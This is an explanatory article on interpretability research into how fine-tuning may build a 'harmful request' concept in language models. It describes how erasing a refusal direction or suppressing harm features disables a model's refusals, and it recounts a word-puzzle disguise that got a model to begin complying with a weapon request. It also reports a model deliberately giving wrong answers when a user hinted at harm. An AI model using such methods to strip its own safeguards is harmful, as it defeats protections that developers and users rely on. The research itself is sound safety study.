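# How fine-tuning combines a language model's existing concepts into new ones

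## What it means for fine-tuning to make a new concept out of old ones

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In doing so, it learns most of its concepts, from grammatical number to the state of Texas. Fine-tuning is any later training that changes the network. It uses far less text and usually has a narrower aim, such as turning a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

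Researchers don't yet know whether fine-tuning only brings out abilities that a model learned in pretraining, or also combines existing concepts into ones that the pretrained network did not have. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had formed a general "harmful request" concept out of many specific kinds of harm. Judging such a proposal requires an account of what a concept is inside a network and what would make one new.

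### Pretraining, imitation and reward

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At each step of pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the objective is to minimise the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), in which each term is large when the model gave the next token a low probability. The model's concepts aren't specified in advance. It forms a representation of Texas, for example, because this helps it predict text about Dallas, oil, the Alamo and many other subjects. Pretraining produces the base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions.

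Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally keeps that objective but changes the text. Developers supply prompts with the responses they want, and the model learns to imitate those responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and the algorithm makes the better-scored ones more likely. The scores can come from a human rater, a second model that predicts human ratings, or a program that checks a sum, for example. SFT examples can therefore include responses that the base model would hardly ever have written, whereas RL can only reinforce responses the model has produced itself. Many commercial assistants go through both kinds of training, so a difference between a base model and the finished assistant does not by itself show which kind caused it.

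### Features and directions

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a text, change. The activations at one layer and one token form a vector, often with thousands of entries. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adopts the common working assumption that this vector is a sum of simpler vectors that stand for specific concepts. Each of these simpler vectors is called a direction. Researchers can measure how far the activations point along a direction, add more of it, or subtract it. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to one recognisable concept, and most of this work represents a feature as a direction.

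Single neurons are a poor place to look for features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to overlap them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the overlap apart. It rewrites an activation vector h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction from a large dictionary, and each z is the strength with which that direction is present. The dictionary holds many more directions than h has entries. Training penalises two things, the squared error between h and its reconstruction and the amount of activity among the z's, so that a handful of directions has to account for each vector. The language model itself stays frozen throughout, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, and researchers afterwards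 interpret each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most or by intervening on it.

A researcher's label for a feature is a guess about what the feature responds to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as weakly supported when the only evidence is selected examples that activate the feature. The label has more support if it predicts the feature's behaviour on unseen text, and more still if the feature stays inactive on closely related text that the label doesn't cover. For example, a "Texas" feature should not activate on mentions of Oklahoma.

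### Why intervention is stronger evidence than correlation

Even a well-chosen label establishes only a correlation. The feature may be part of the computation that produces the answer, or it may reflect a result that the model reached another way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the second case to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it, and describes an experiment to distinguish the two. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Before Claude answered, they could read "soccer" from its activations. When they replaced the "soccer" pattern with an equally strong "rugby" pattern, Claude named rugby, which showed that the pattern affected the answer.

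A causal intervention of this kind can also show when a concept matters. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that does its intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written words. Transplanting an intermediate result from one prompt into another at the start of this hidden reasoning switched the answer to the first prompt's answer in 90.1% of cases. By the fifth hidden step, it did so in only 0.5% of cases, apparently because the model no longer used that information.

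Interventions can mislead too. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction discards whatever the SAE failed to capture, so any change in output combines the effect of the edit with the effect of that loss. Adding only the intended difference to the original vector avoids this problem because it preserves the rest of the vector. An edit can also change the output through a route that the model had not been using, as in a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss at length. The edited direction had two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, which changed the answer. Interventions can also miss a feature that the model really uses, because removing it may have no visible effect if another pathway does the same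 job. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a feature can control an output, but somewhat weaker evidence that it normally does.

### A combination made on the spot

Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The model might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the intermediate step with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates part of the model's computation using 30 million features. It produces a graph of how features influence each other on a given prompt. Here, features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" fed into a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group both fed into a group that promotes the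 word "Austin".

Because the graph describes the imitation, the researchers checked it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the capital-naming group was largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, the model gave completions that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento". When they substituted features for places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less naturally.

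The intermediate step also appears in other models and with other tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the same question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using its ordinary neurons and no learned dictionary. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Claude. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons again produced the capitals of other states, though steering the group for the word "state" did not change the top answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from several laboratories, saw the "Texas" step in the much weaker Gemma-2-2B, alongside shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Claude also has such shortcuts alongside its two-step route. These examples are successful cases, and the Anthropic team estimates that its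 graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

The model can answer this example without having a concept of "the capital of the state containing Dallas". Its weights store the separate facts and the means of connecting them, but the connection itself exists only in the activations while the model processes the prompt, so the model has to make it again for each new prompt. Sometimes it fails to. When Redwood Research had models answer two-step questions without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% right. Adding a meaningless string of numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt raised its score to 60%, and raised its score on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. This suggests that combining facts on the spot depends on how much computation the prompt allows. The figures are rough because the test needed a makeshift way to stop Gemini from writing out its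 reasoning.

Fine-tuning creates a composite concept when it changes the weights so that concepts the base model already had are combined into a single unit. This unit is available on every prompt, even if a given prompt doesn't activate it. A model can also combine concepts temporarily while processing a prompt. The difference is like that between having the concept of an aunt and working out who "my father's sister" is each time the phrase comes up. A graph for a single prompt can't show which kind of combination a model is using, because both may appear as a feature with several inputs. Researchers have to look across many prompts or at the weights.

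### Four ways of joining concepts

Concepts can join in at least four ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Reuse* occurs when an existing feature becomes active in contexts where it was previously inactive. For example, a nurse who has learned to recognise pain in children's faces may start to recognise it in adults who cannot speak. Her concept of pain is the same, but she now applies it to more people. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for addition were active both in arithmetic problems and in quite different texts that happened to require a sum. This shows that the features have a wide range, but we would also need to know that their range was narrower in the base model to call this reuse through fine-tuning.

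In *aggregation*, many specific features come to feed one more general feature. A cook knows separately that peanuts, shellfish and sesame make certain guests ill, and later learns to ask of any dish whether it contains an allergen. The simplest mathematical picture is a general feature g with inputs f₁, f₂, …, fₙ:

g = max(0, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ − θ)

When the weights w are positive and the threshold θ is low, any one strong input activates g, as with "allergen". With a high threshold, g activates only when several inputs are present at once, which makes a narrower concept, such as a dish that is both vegan and free of nuts. Aggregation here means the low-threshold case.

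*Attachment* ties an existing concept to a new name, character or context. For example, someone who already has the concept of punctuality might work with Maria for a few weeks and then think of punctuality when her name comes up. Attachment differs from reuse in what activates the concept. The nurse's concept of pain responds to actual signs of pain, but Maria's name brings punctuality to mind even on a day when she is late. The two can look alike from outside because in both cases an old feature becomes active somewhere new.

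In *chaining*, the output of one fact or skill becomes the input of another. A traveller hears that a conference has moved to Porto, already knows that Porto is in Portugal, and packs a Portuguese phrasebook. The Dallas prompt is also a chain, and both of its links plausibly come from pretraining. Fine-tuning contributes if it supplies one of the links or makes the step from one to the other more reliable. Chaining is the weakest case of producing a composite concept, because a chain can work without creating a new unit. Even if training stored the result, so that the model went from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, the model might only have learned another fact.

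### Four tests for a composite concept

The claim that fine-tuning made a new concept out of old ones combines several claims, and a study can support some of them without addressing the rest.

Fine-tuning has created a general feature only if the base model lacked it. If the feature was already there, fine-tuning may have strengthened it or attached it to the assistant's replies. Behaviour is a poor guide to whether the feature was there, because a base model that never refuses anything might still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Failing to find the feature in the base model's SAE dictionary doesn't settle the question either. SAEs sometimes split one concept across several features, and sometimes a specialised feature absorbs part of a general one, so that a "Texas" feature activates and the feature for US states does not. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore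 warn against reading an inactive feature as missing information. The safest comparison applies the same measurement to the model before and after fine-tuning.

A unit combines older concepts only if it is causally built from them. A feature for allergens might respond to all the right dishes because it receives input from the features for peanuts and sesame. It might also do so because fine-tuning taught it a new list of words, which would not be a combination. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by suppressing the peanut and sesame features. If the allergen feature is built from them, it should weaken, while features that do not depend on them should hold steady. The "Dallas" and "Texas" features behaved this way. Researchers must also check the base model again to confirm that the supposedly older features existed before fine-tuning.

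One test of a new concept is whether it works on cases absent from the fine-tuning data. A lookup table of the training examples could be new and draw on old features without being a general concept. A cook who understands what an allergen is will check for lupin flour on hearing that lupin makes some people ill, even though lupin wasn't on the original list. The test gets harder as the new cases get further from the old ones. A reworded training example is the easiest case, a new member of a familiar category is harder, and a category that fine-tuning never touched is the hardest. It is hard for outsiders to run this test on commercial models because developers seldom publish their fine-tuning data, so nobody else can be sure what it left out.

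One test of a concept learned in fine-tuning is whether it can combine with other concepts, since some learned units may only trigger one stock response. Anthropic researchers gave Claude four prompts asking for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and in each they made the same internal change, replacing "France" with "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so four different computations were using one representation. The concept of France didn't come from fine-tuning, but the same experiment would suit one that did. A concept can be used in several computations without controlling every related task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue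 the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

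## The "harmful request" concept in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. The request isn't worded threateningly, so the model has to connect the two chemicals with a danger, and the danger with a kind of request that it declines. Lindsey and colleagues traced this refusal through the model and compared it with other refusals. They concluded that a general "harmful request" concept had apparently formed during fine-tuning, out of concepts from pretraining. Their evidence for how the concept works in the finished model is fairly strong, but their evidence for when it formed is much weaker.

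### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In each layer of a language model, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a group of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model by putting the transcoder from the Dallas example in place of Claude's MLP neurons. They kept the original model's attention, recording how it moved information on each prompt and holding that pattern fixed. They also added error nodes, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference wherever the features fail to reproduce what the neurons do.

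With attention and errors held fixed, the input to any feature t is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model:

input to t = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + … + aₙwₙₜ + errors and constants

Here each a is the activity of an earlier feature, and each w is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. A positive product pushes t towards activating, and a negative one inhibits it. An attribution graph draws these products as arrows between features. The researchers worked backwards from the word Claude produced, deleted the features and arrows that made little difference, and grouped related features into clusters by hand.

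The researchers also estimated global weights, which don't depend on the prompt, to find out which features usually influence each other. They scaled the connection between two features by how active the source feature tends to be when the target is active, so a strong connection between features that never occur together gets little weight. Using these weights, a researcher can list the features that typically influence a given feature and the ones it typically influences.

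As with the Dallas prompt, the researchers finished by intervening in Claude itself. They suppressed a cluster by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, then recorded how other clusters and Claude's reply changed. They had labelled the clusters before measuring any effects. Some agreement between the graph and the intervention is guaranteed, because the technique holds activations in the edited layers at their new values, so the direct effects on features within those layers must match the graph. The researchers gave the most weight to Claude's reply because it could still have contradicted the graph.

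### The refused advertisement

Claude's refusals normally begin "I apologize", so the researchers took the word "I" as a stand-in for the decision to refuse and traced backwards from it. The prompt activated features for bleach, ammonia, cleaning and the dangers of mixing household chemicals. In the graph, these led to a "harmful request" cluster, which responds to harmful requests from a human, then to a cluster for refusing, and then to features that promote "I". The boundaries between these clusters were fuzzy. A side branch contained features for warning the user, but the assistant and refusal features suppressed it. The researchers attributed this suppression to strong training towards a standard refusal.

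When the researchers suppressed the danger features, the refusal and warning features weakened, and Claude wrote the advertisement. It still added a warning later in its reply, because the researchers had not suppressed the danger features on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" there. Suppressing the features that mark a text as a conversation between a human and an assistant also removed the standard refusal, but in that case Claude opened with a warning in capital letters not to mix the two chemicals.

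Suppressing only the "harmful request" features stopped Claude from refusing immediately, but Claude wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement. It could still use the fact that the mixture is dangerous, even though it no longer treated the request as one to refuse. The general concept is therefore separate from the specific danger but depends on it, as one would expect if the model had built the general concept from the specific danger, at least for this prompt.

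Another experiment activated a feature instead of suppressing one. The prompt disguised a request for weapon-making instructions as a word puzzle, and Claude named the weapon and began to comply before it stopped itself. Just after Claude wrote the weapon's name, features for the weapon were active, but the "harmful request" features barely responded. The researchers then activated a feature for *making* the weapon at that point, at ten times the strength it reached later in the response. The "harmful request" features became active and Claude could refuse at once, although the probability of refusal was at most 6% at every strength the researchers tried. Activating features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts had much less effect. The general concept apparently responds when somebody asks for something harmful, and a mention of the harmful thing isn't enough.

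### Many kinds of harm, one kind of request

Lindsey and colleagues then used the global weights to find which features typically provide input to a "harmful request" feature. They found features for particular harms, including assassination, blackmail and criminals. These features respond to their subjects in ordinary text as well as in conversations. The researchers also followed the weights in the other direction and found refusal features in deeper layers.

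As a check, the researchers computed attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused, and these had strong global connections to one another. They fell into two categories. Features in the first category each responded to a particular danger, such as a backdoor in the context of hacking, and were active mostly in the kind of text used for pretraining. They fed into features in the second category, which responded to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a human made the request to an assistant.

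This is aggregation with an added condition. For a "harmful request" feature g, the earlier formula needs one more term:

g = max(0, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + vr − θ)

where each f is a feature for a particular harm, r is the activity of features for a request in a conversation, and the weights w and v are positive. If the threshold θ is higher than either a single harm or a request can reach alone, g activates when any one harm occurs together with a request. An encyclopedia article on assassination has the harm without the request, and a user asking for a cake recipe supplies the request without the harm. The real network is messier than this, but the formula captures why the feature is more than a list of dangerous topics.

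"The harmful request concept" is best understood as shorthand for a family of overlapping features. The several dozen features formed weak clusters with different meanings, which the researchers took as a sign of something more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. The number of features is weak evidence of the number of concepts, however, because a dictionary of 30 million features can split one concept into many.

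The survey makes the finding less dependent on one well-chosen example, but averaging over 200 varied prompts favours features that many of them share, so general features were likely to rank highest if any existed. The survey shows that these features exist and affect refusals, but not what fraction of refusals depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and their selection "undoubtedly a biased sample". The graphs also omit how the model determines which tokens to attend to, and the researchers suspected that attention played an important part in the disguised weapon request.

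### Harm and refusal features in open models

Researchers can check the general structure in models whose weights are public. An earlier study by Arditi and colleagues had found that many open chat models have a refusal direction. To estimate it, researchers average a model's activations over harmful instructions and subtract the average over harmless ones. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length one, they can erase it from an activation vector h with

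h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Erasing the direction throughout the model disables refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. These results show that the direction controls refusal, but not how the model decides which requests to refuse. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) traces the direction back to the features that drive it. On a prompt about hugging, for example, the most influential feature was one for "sexual content", which is consistent with specific harm features feeding a more general mechanism.

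*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this link across seven categories of harm in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each category, the researchers selected features that lay close to the refusal direction and strongly affected the start of a refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were selected for all seven categories. The researchers classified these as refusal features and the rest, which varied by category, as harm features. In every category, suppressing the shared features disabled refusal far more effectively than suppressing harm features taken from another category.

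The next experiment tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a random set of features a hundred times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would begin with "I" also fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random set. Part of this gap may arise because Yeo and colleagues chose harm features that all lie close to the refusal direction. Suppressing them may weaken the refusal features just because their directions overlap, and a random set mostly lacks that overlap. The result still supports the idea that the harm features drive the refusal features, but the evidence would be stronger with a control set equally close to the refusal direction.

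Chat models also seem to represent harm and refusal at different positions in the text. They receive a user's instruction wrapped in marker tokens, which show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of the instruction group by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the closing markers group by whether the model refuses. The two groupings didn't always agree. Steering along the harmfulness direction could produce refusals, so a direction that triggers refusal does not necessarily represent refusal. In a task designed to separate the two, steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects. Lindsey and colleagues had similarly suggested that some of the directions in earlier work might represent harm in general more than an assistant's refusal.

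The closing markers matter for fine-tuning because they belong to a conversation format that ordinary text rarely contains. In Claude, "harmful request" features often activate on the line breaks between the human's request and the word "Assistant". Yeo and colleagues likewise found that their refusal features peaked at the final chat markers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that leaving those markers out reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B Chat, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B Instruct, and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Fine-tuning evidently made refusal depend partly on this format, though the models still refused most harmful instructions without the markers.

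### Did the concept exist before fine-tuning?

Lindsey and colleagues state their conclusion about fine-tuning with varying confidence. When they present the refusal results, they call the evidence "suggestive of the hypothesis" that the model learns concepts of separate harms in pretraining and fine-tuning connects them. In their closing discussion, they write that the model "appears to have formed a new abstraction". They report no test of Haiku's base model in their account of refusals, so they inferred this conclusion from the fine-tuned model.

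Features for particular harms are active mostly in pretraining-style text, while the general "harmful request" features are active mostly in conversations like those used for fine-tuning. This is part of the basis for inferring that fine-tuning combined the specific features into the general ones, but where a feature is active doesn't show when the model learned it. Pretraining text includes interviews, forum threads and fictional dialogue, and in some of these one person asks for help with a crime and another refuses. A base model could form a concept of harmful requests from such passages and seldom use it elsewhere.

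The other part comes from feature dictionaries that the researchers trained only on pretraining data, which contained very few refusal features. Restricting a dictionary's training data is different from examining a model before fine-tuning, however. A dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activations it receives, so a feature for a pattern that almost never occurs in them would barely improve its reconstruction. The dictionaries would therefore contain few refusal features whether the base model lacked them or had them but rarely activated them on pretraining text, and the observation does little to separate these two possibilities. It also concerns refusal features, while the proposed new concept is that of a harmful request, which comes one step earlier in the chain.

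The dictionary result counts against a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning just took a feature common in ordinary text and used it in conversations. A dictionary trained on pretraining data can detect that kind of reuse, and one did so in a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. If Haiku's refusal features had been common in ordinary text, the dictionaries should have contained more of them.

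Yeo and colleagues provide some counterevidence. They trained SAEs on base-model activations and found features that controlled refusal in the chat models. Some of the shared features seemed to concern compliance or approval, which a base model could well have learned from ordinary text. Researchers have also reconstructed a refusal direction from base-model features. But an SAE with many thousands of directions can approximate a new direction by combining several old ones, so these results don't show that the base model already used such features together to recognise or refuse harmful requests. It may only have had the components that fine-tuning later combined.

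Anthropic researchers later tested Haiku's base model on a narrower task. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. A feature for "correct answer" still usually responded more strongly to the right option, so the model appeared to represent the right answer without giving it.

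The interference occurred in certain attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to use. These heads normally pick out the correct option. Here, features that detect harm interacted with a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when the assistant refuses and offers a safer alternative, and this shifted the heads' attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer didn't reliably help, perhaps because the model spreads its assessment of harm over many features and layers. The "refuse and redirect" feature also seems to contribute when a user lists symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, or wants help writing a fake invoice, which suggests that it does more than trigger a standard refusal.

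The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the statement of harmful intent, so fine-tuning changed how such statements affect Haiku's answers. But the base model might have lacked a concept of harmful intent, or it might have had one that didn't affect which answer it chose. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the refuse-and-redirect mechanism arose after pretraining or already existed and spread to new contexts. They also present the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

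### Refusals by base models

Other base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. In one test with 100 harmful instructions in a conversation format, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their fine-tuned counterparts. The test identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", and small changes to the prompt can shift a base model's behaviour considerably, so the exact rate is uncertain, but refusals were common. A refusal is a plausible continuation of a dialogue in which an assistant receives a harmful instruction.

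Adding a refusal direction, taken from either the base or the fine-tuned model, made the Qwen and Gemma base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful instructions, and it also caused refusals of harmless ones. Erasing the direction almost eliminated their refusals. In these two models, fine-tuning seems mainly to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had. This seriously weakens any general claim that refusal, or the concept behind it, starts with fine-tuning.

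One reply is that recent base models have already been trained on much of what fine-tuning normally provides. Qwen and Gemma were pretrained after the release of ChatGPT, when its refusals had already spread across the web. Qwen2's developers also report adding instruction-following examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models to its pretraining data, and they may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. If so, a concept found in a base model could still come from training on assistant dialogues.

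LLaMA 1's web data predate ChatGPT, yet its base model still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it often wrote that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Erasing the refusal direction did not stop these refusals. Pythia 12B, trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13%. Training on ordinary text is therefore enough to produce some refusals, but a model that writes "I don't know how to do that" hasn't necessarily recognised a request as harmful. These older models are weaker evidence than Qwen and Gemma that a base model has the general concept.

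None of this settles the question for Haiku, because outsiders don't know how much assistant dialogue its pretraining data contained. A more direct test would run the same conversations through Haiku's base model and the finished model, and compare their activations using a single dictionary of features trained on both. If the "harmful request" features stayed inactive in the base model across many kinds of harm, while the features for particular harms responded normally, that would be strong evidence that fine-tuning had built the general concept. If the "harmful request" features responded to all those harms in the base model but didn't affect its reply, fine-tuning would have connected an existing concept to refusal. If the base model had a general concept that covered violence and theft but missed dangerous household chemicals, fine-tuning would have extended it.

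## Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

The researchers who traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku studied only the finished assistant, so they couldn't observe which of its features were new. The developers of many open models publish both the base model and a chat version (the same network after fine-tuning as an assistant), so anyone can run the same text through both and compare the activations, a method called model diffing. Some researchers report that fine-tuning mostly rearranges features the base model already had, and others that it adds features the base model lacked. Both groups describe activations with dictionaries of features, and they disagree partly because the choice of dictionary affects what can count as new.

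### Reading a chat model with its base model's dictionary

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning rearranges existing features. They trained SAEs on six base models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each network. Each SAE had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active on any one token. They trained the SAEs only on the base models' activations on pretraining-style text, then applied them unchanged to the chat models and measured how much of the variance in the activations the reconstructions missed.

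If fine-tuning had given the chat models many new directions, the old dictionaries should have done badly on them. Switching from pretraining-style text to conversations, while still using the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on conversations added another 2–3%. Most of the total loss of 7–8% therefore came from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. Compared with dictionaries trained on the chat models themselves, the loss was about 9%. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, we can learn little from Qwen about what fine-tuning adds.

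A low average loss has a less interesting explanation, which is that fine-tuning barely moves most activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the same pretraining-style text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) These were 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. On them, the researchers computed an explained ratio:

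ER = (mean squared distance from x_chat to its reconstruction) / (mean squared distance from x_chat to x_base)

where x_chat and x_base are the two models' activations on the same token. The denominator measures how far apart the models are, and the numerator measures how far the base dictionary's reconstruction falls from the chat activation. If the dictionary did no better than repeat the base model's activation, the ratio would be 1. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the old features captured a good part of what fine-tuning had changed. This rules out the idea that the dictionaries transfer only because the activations are similar. The choice of tokens does favour a low ratio, however, because a token qualified by having very different activations in the two models, which tends to make the denominator large.

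A second measure, the intersection ratio, compares which features are active in the two models on the same token:

IR = (number of features active in both) / (number active in at least one)

The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, the two shared between about 18 and 67, which rules out the idea that fine-tuning only turns the same features up or down. Galichin and colleagues call the change feature drift, meaning that existing features become active in different contexts or at different strengths, so much of it would be reuse. The ratio probably overstates the change because it gives a feature that barely makes the top 100 the same weight as the strongest one, and a small shift in the activation can replace many of the weak features. Two base-model activations as far apart as the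 base and fine-tuned ones might also share few features, and measuring their overlap would show how much of the turnover is specific to fine-tuning.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The same team then used Gemma-2-2B to test whether feature drift could explain refusal. In both the base model and the chat model, they measured how much more active each feature in the base model's dictionary was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They took the 64 features with the largest difference in each model, then looked for the weighted sum of each set, with no negative weights, that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

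The sum of the features chosen from the chat model had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for those chosen from the base model. Both cosines are above chance, since even the best combination of 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would average about 0.17. The two sets of 64 features had only 5 in common, so fine-tuning had apparently made harmful instructions activate a largely different group of existing features.

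A cosine of 0.51 still leaves most of the direction unexplained. Let r be the refusal direction and s the closest weighted sum. At the best fit, the error r − s is at right angles to s, so by Pythagoras' theorem

‖r‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖r − s‖²

The cosine between r and s is ‖s‖/‖r‖, so dividing by ‖r‖² gives

unexplained share = ‖r − s‖² / ‖r‖² = 1 − cosine²

For the chat model's features, about 74% of the direction's squared length lies outside the sum (1 − 0.51² ≈ 0.74), which agrees with the measured error of 0.738. For the base model's features, the figure is 88%.

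Despite this, the causal test largely succeeded. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts, as rated by a classifier, from 1.0 to about 0.1, much as removing the full refusal direction did. Removing the direction rebuilt from the base model's features reduced it only to about 0.7. Adding the chat-model direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the base-model direction made it refuse fewer than 5%.

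Some of the missing three quarters may have no connection with refusal, because the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless instructions and so also reflects any other differences between them, such as subject and style. Some may consist of old features outside the chosen 64, since the match was still improving as the researchers added features, with a cosine of 0.30 for 8 features and 0.44 for 32. Part of it may also be a direction that fine-tuning created and that the base dictionary can't express with a few features. The causal test can't distinguish between these explanations, because removing one thing a mechanism depends on is enough to disable it.

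A difference in prompt format also weakens the comparison between the two sets of features. The chat model received each instruction in its usual conversation format, whereas the base model received only the instruction followed by a line break. The format strongly affects refusal in chat models, so some of the 59 features that appeared only in the chat model's set may reflect the markers around the instruction. Giving the base model the same markers would help separate the effects of the format from those of fine-tuning.

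### Dictionaries trained on both models

An SAE trained only on a base model has no reason to learn a direction that exists only in the chat model. A crosscoder avoids this limitation by learning one dictionary from both models. For each token, it encodes the two activations as a single set of strengths z and reconstructs each activation with its own directions:

x_base ≈ z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + zₘbₘ

x_chat ≈ z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + zₘcₘ

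A crosscoder gives each feature a direction b in the base model and a direction c in the chat model. Researchers compare the lengths of these directions with the ratio ‖c‖ / (‖b‖ + ‖c‖), which is about 0.5 for a feature that both models share and close to 1 for a feature that only the chat model seems to have. In an early crosscoder study, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported that features for using tools and for apologising were specific to the fine-tuned model. A natural interpretation was that fine-tuning had introduced these concepts.

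In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that a crosscoder can produce such features even when the base model has the concept. The cause is the penalty that early crosscoders used to keep the number of active features low. For each feature, it amounts to

penalty = z(‖b‖ + ‖c‖)

Suppose a concept is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model. Keeping a short b makes the reconstruction slightly more accurate but increases the penalty. If the penalty outweighs the gain, training shrinks b to zero, and the concept wrongly appears absent from the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

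A crosscoder can also split a shared concept into features that each seem to belong to one model, a problem called latent decoupling. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because z(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) equals z‖b‖ + z‖c‖. One shared feature incurs the same penalty as a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that together reconstruct the same activations. The chat-only feature then looks like a new concept even though the base model represents it too.

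The BatchTopK crosscoder drops this penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. A shared concept takes up one of these activations if a single feature represents it and two if it is split, so training favors keeping it as one feature.

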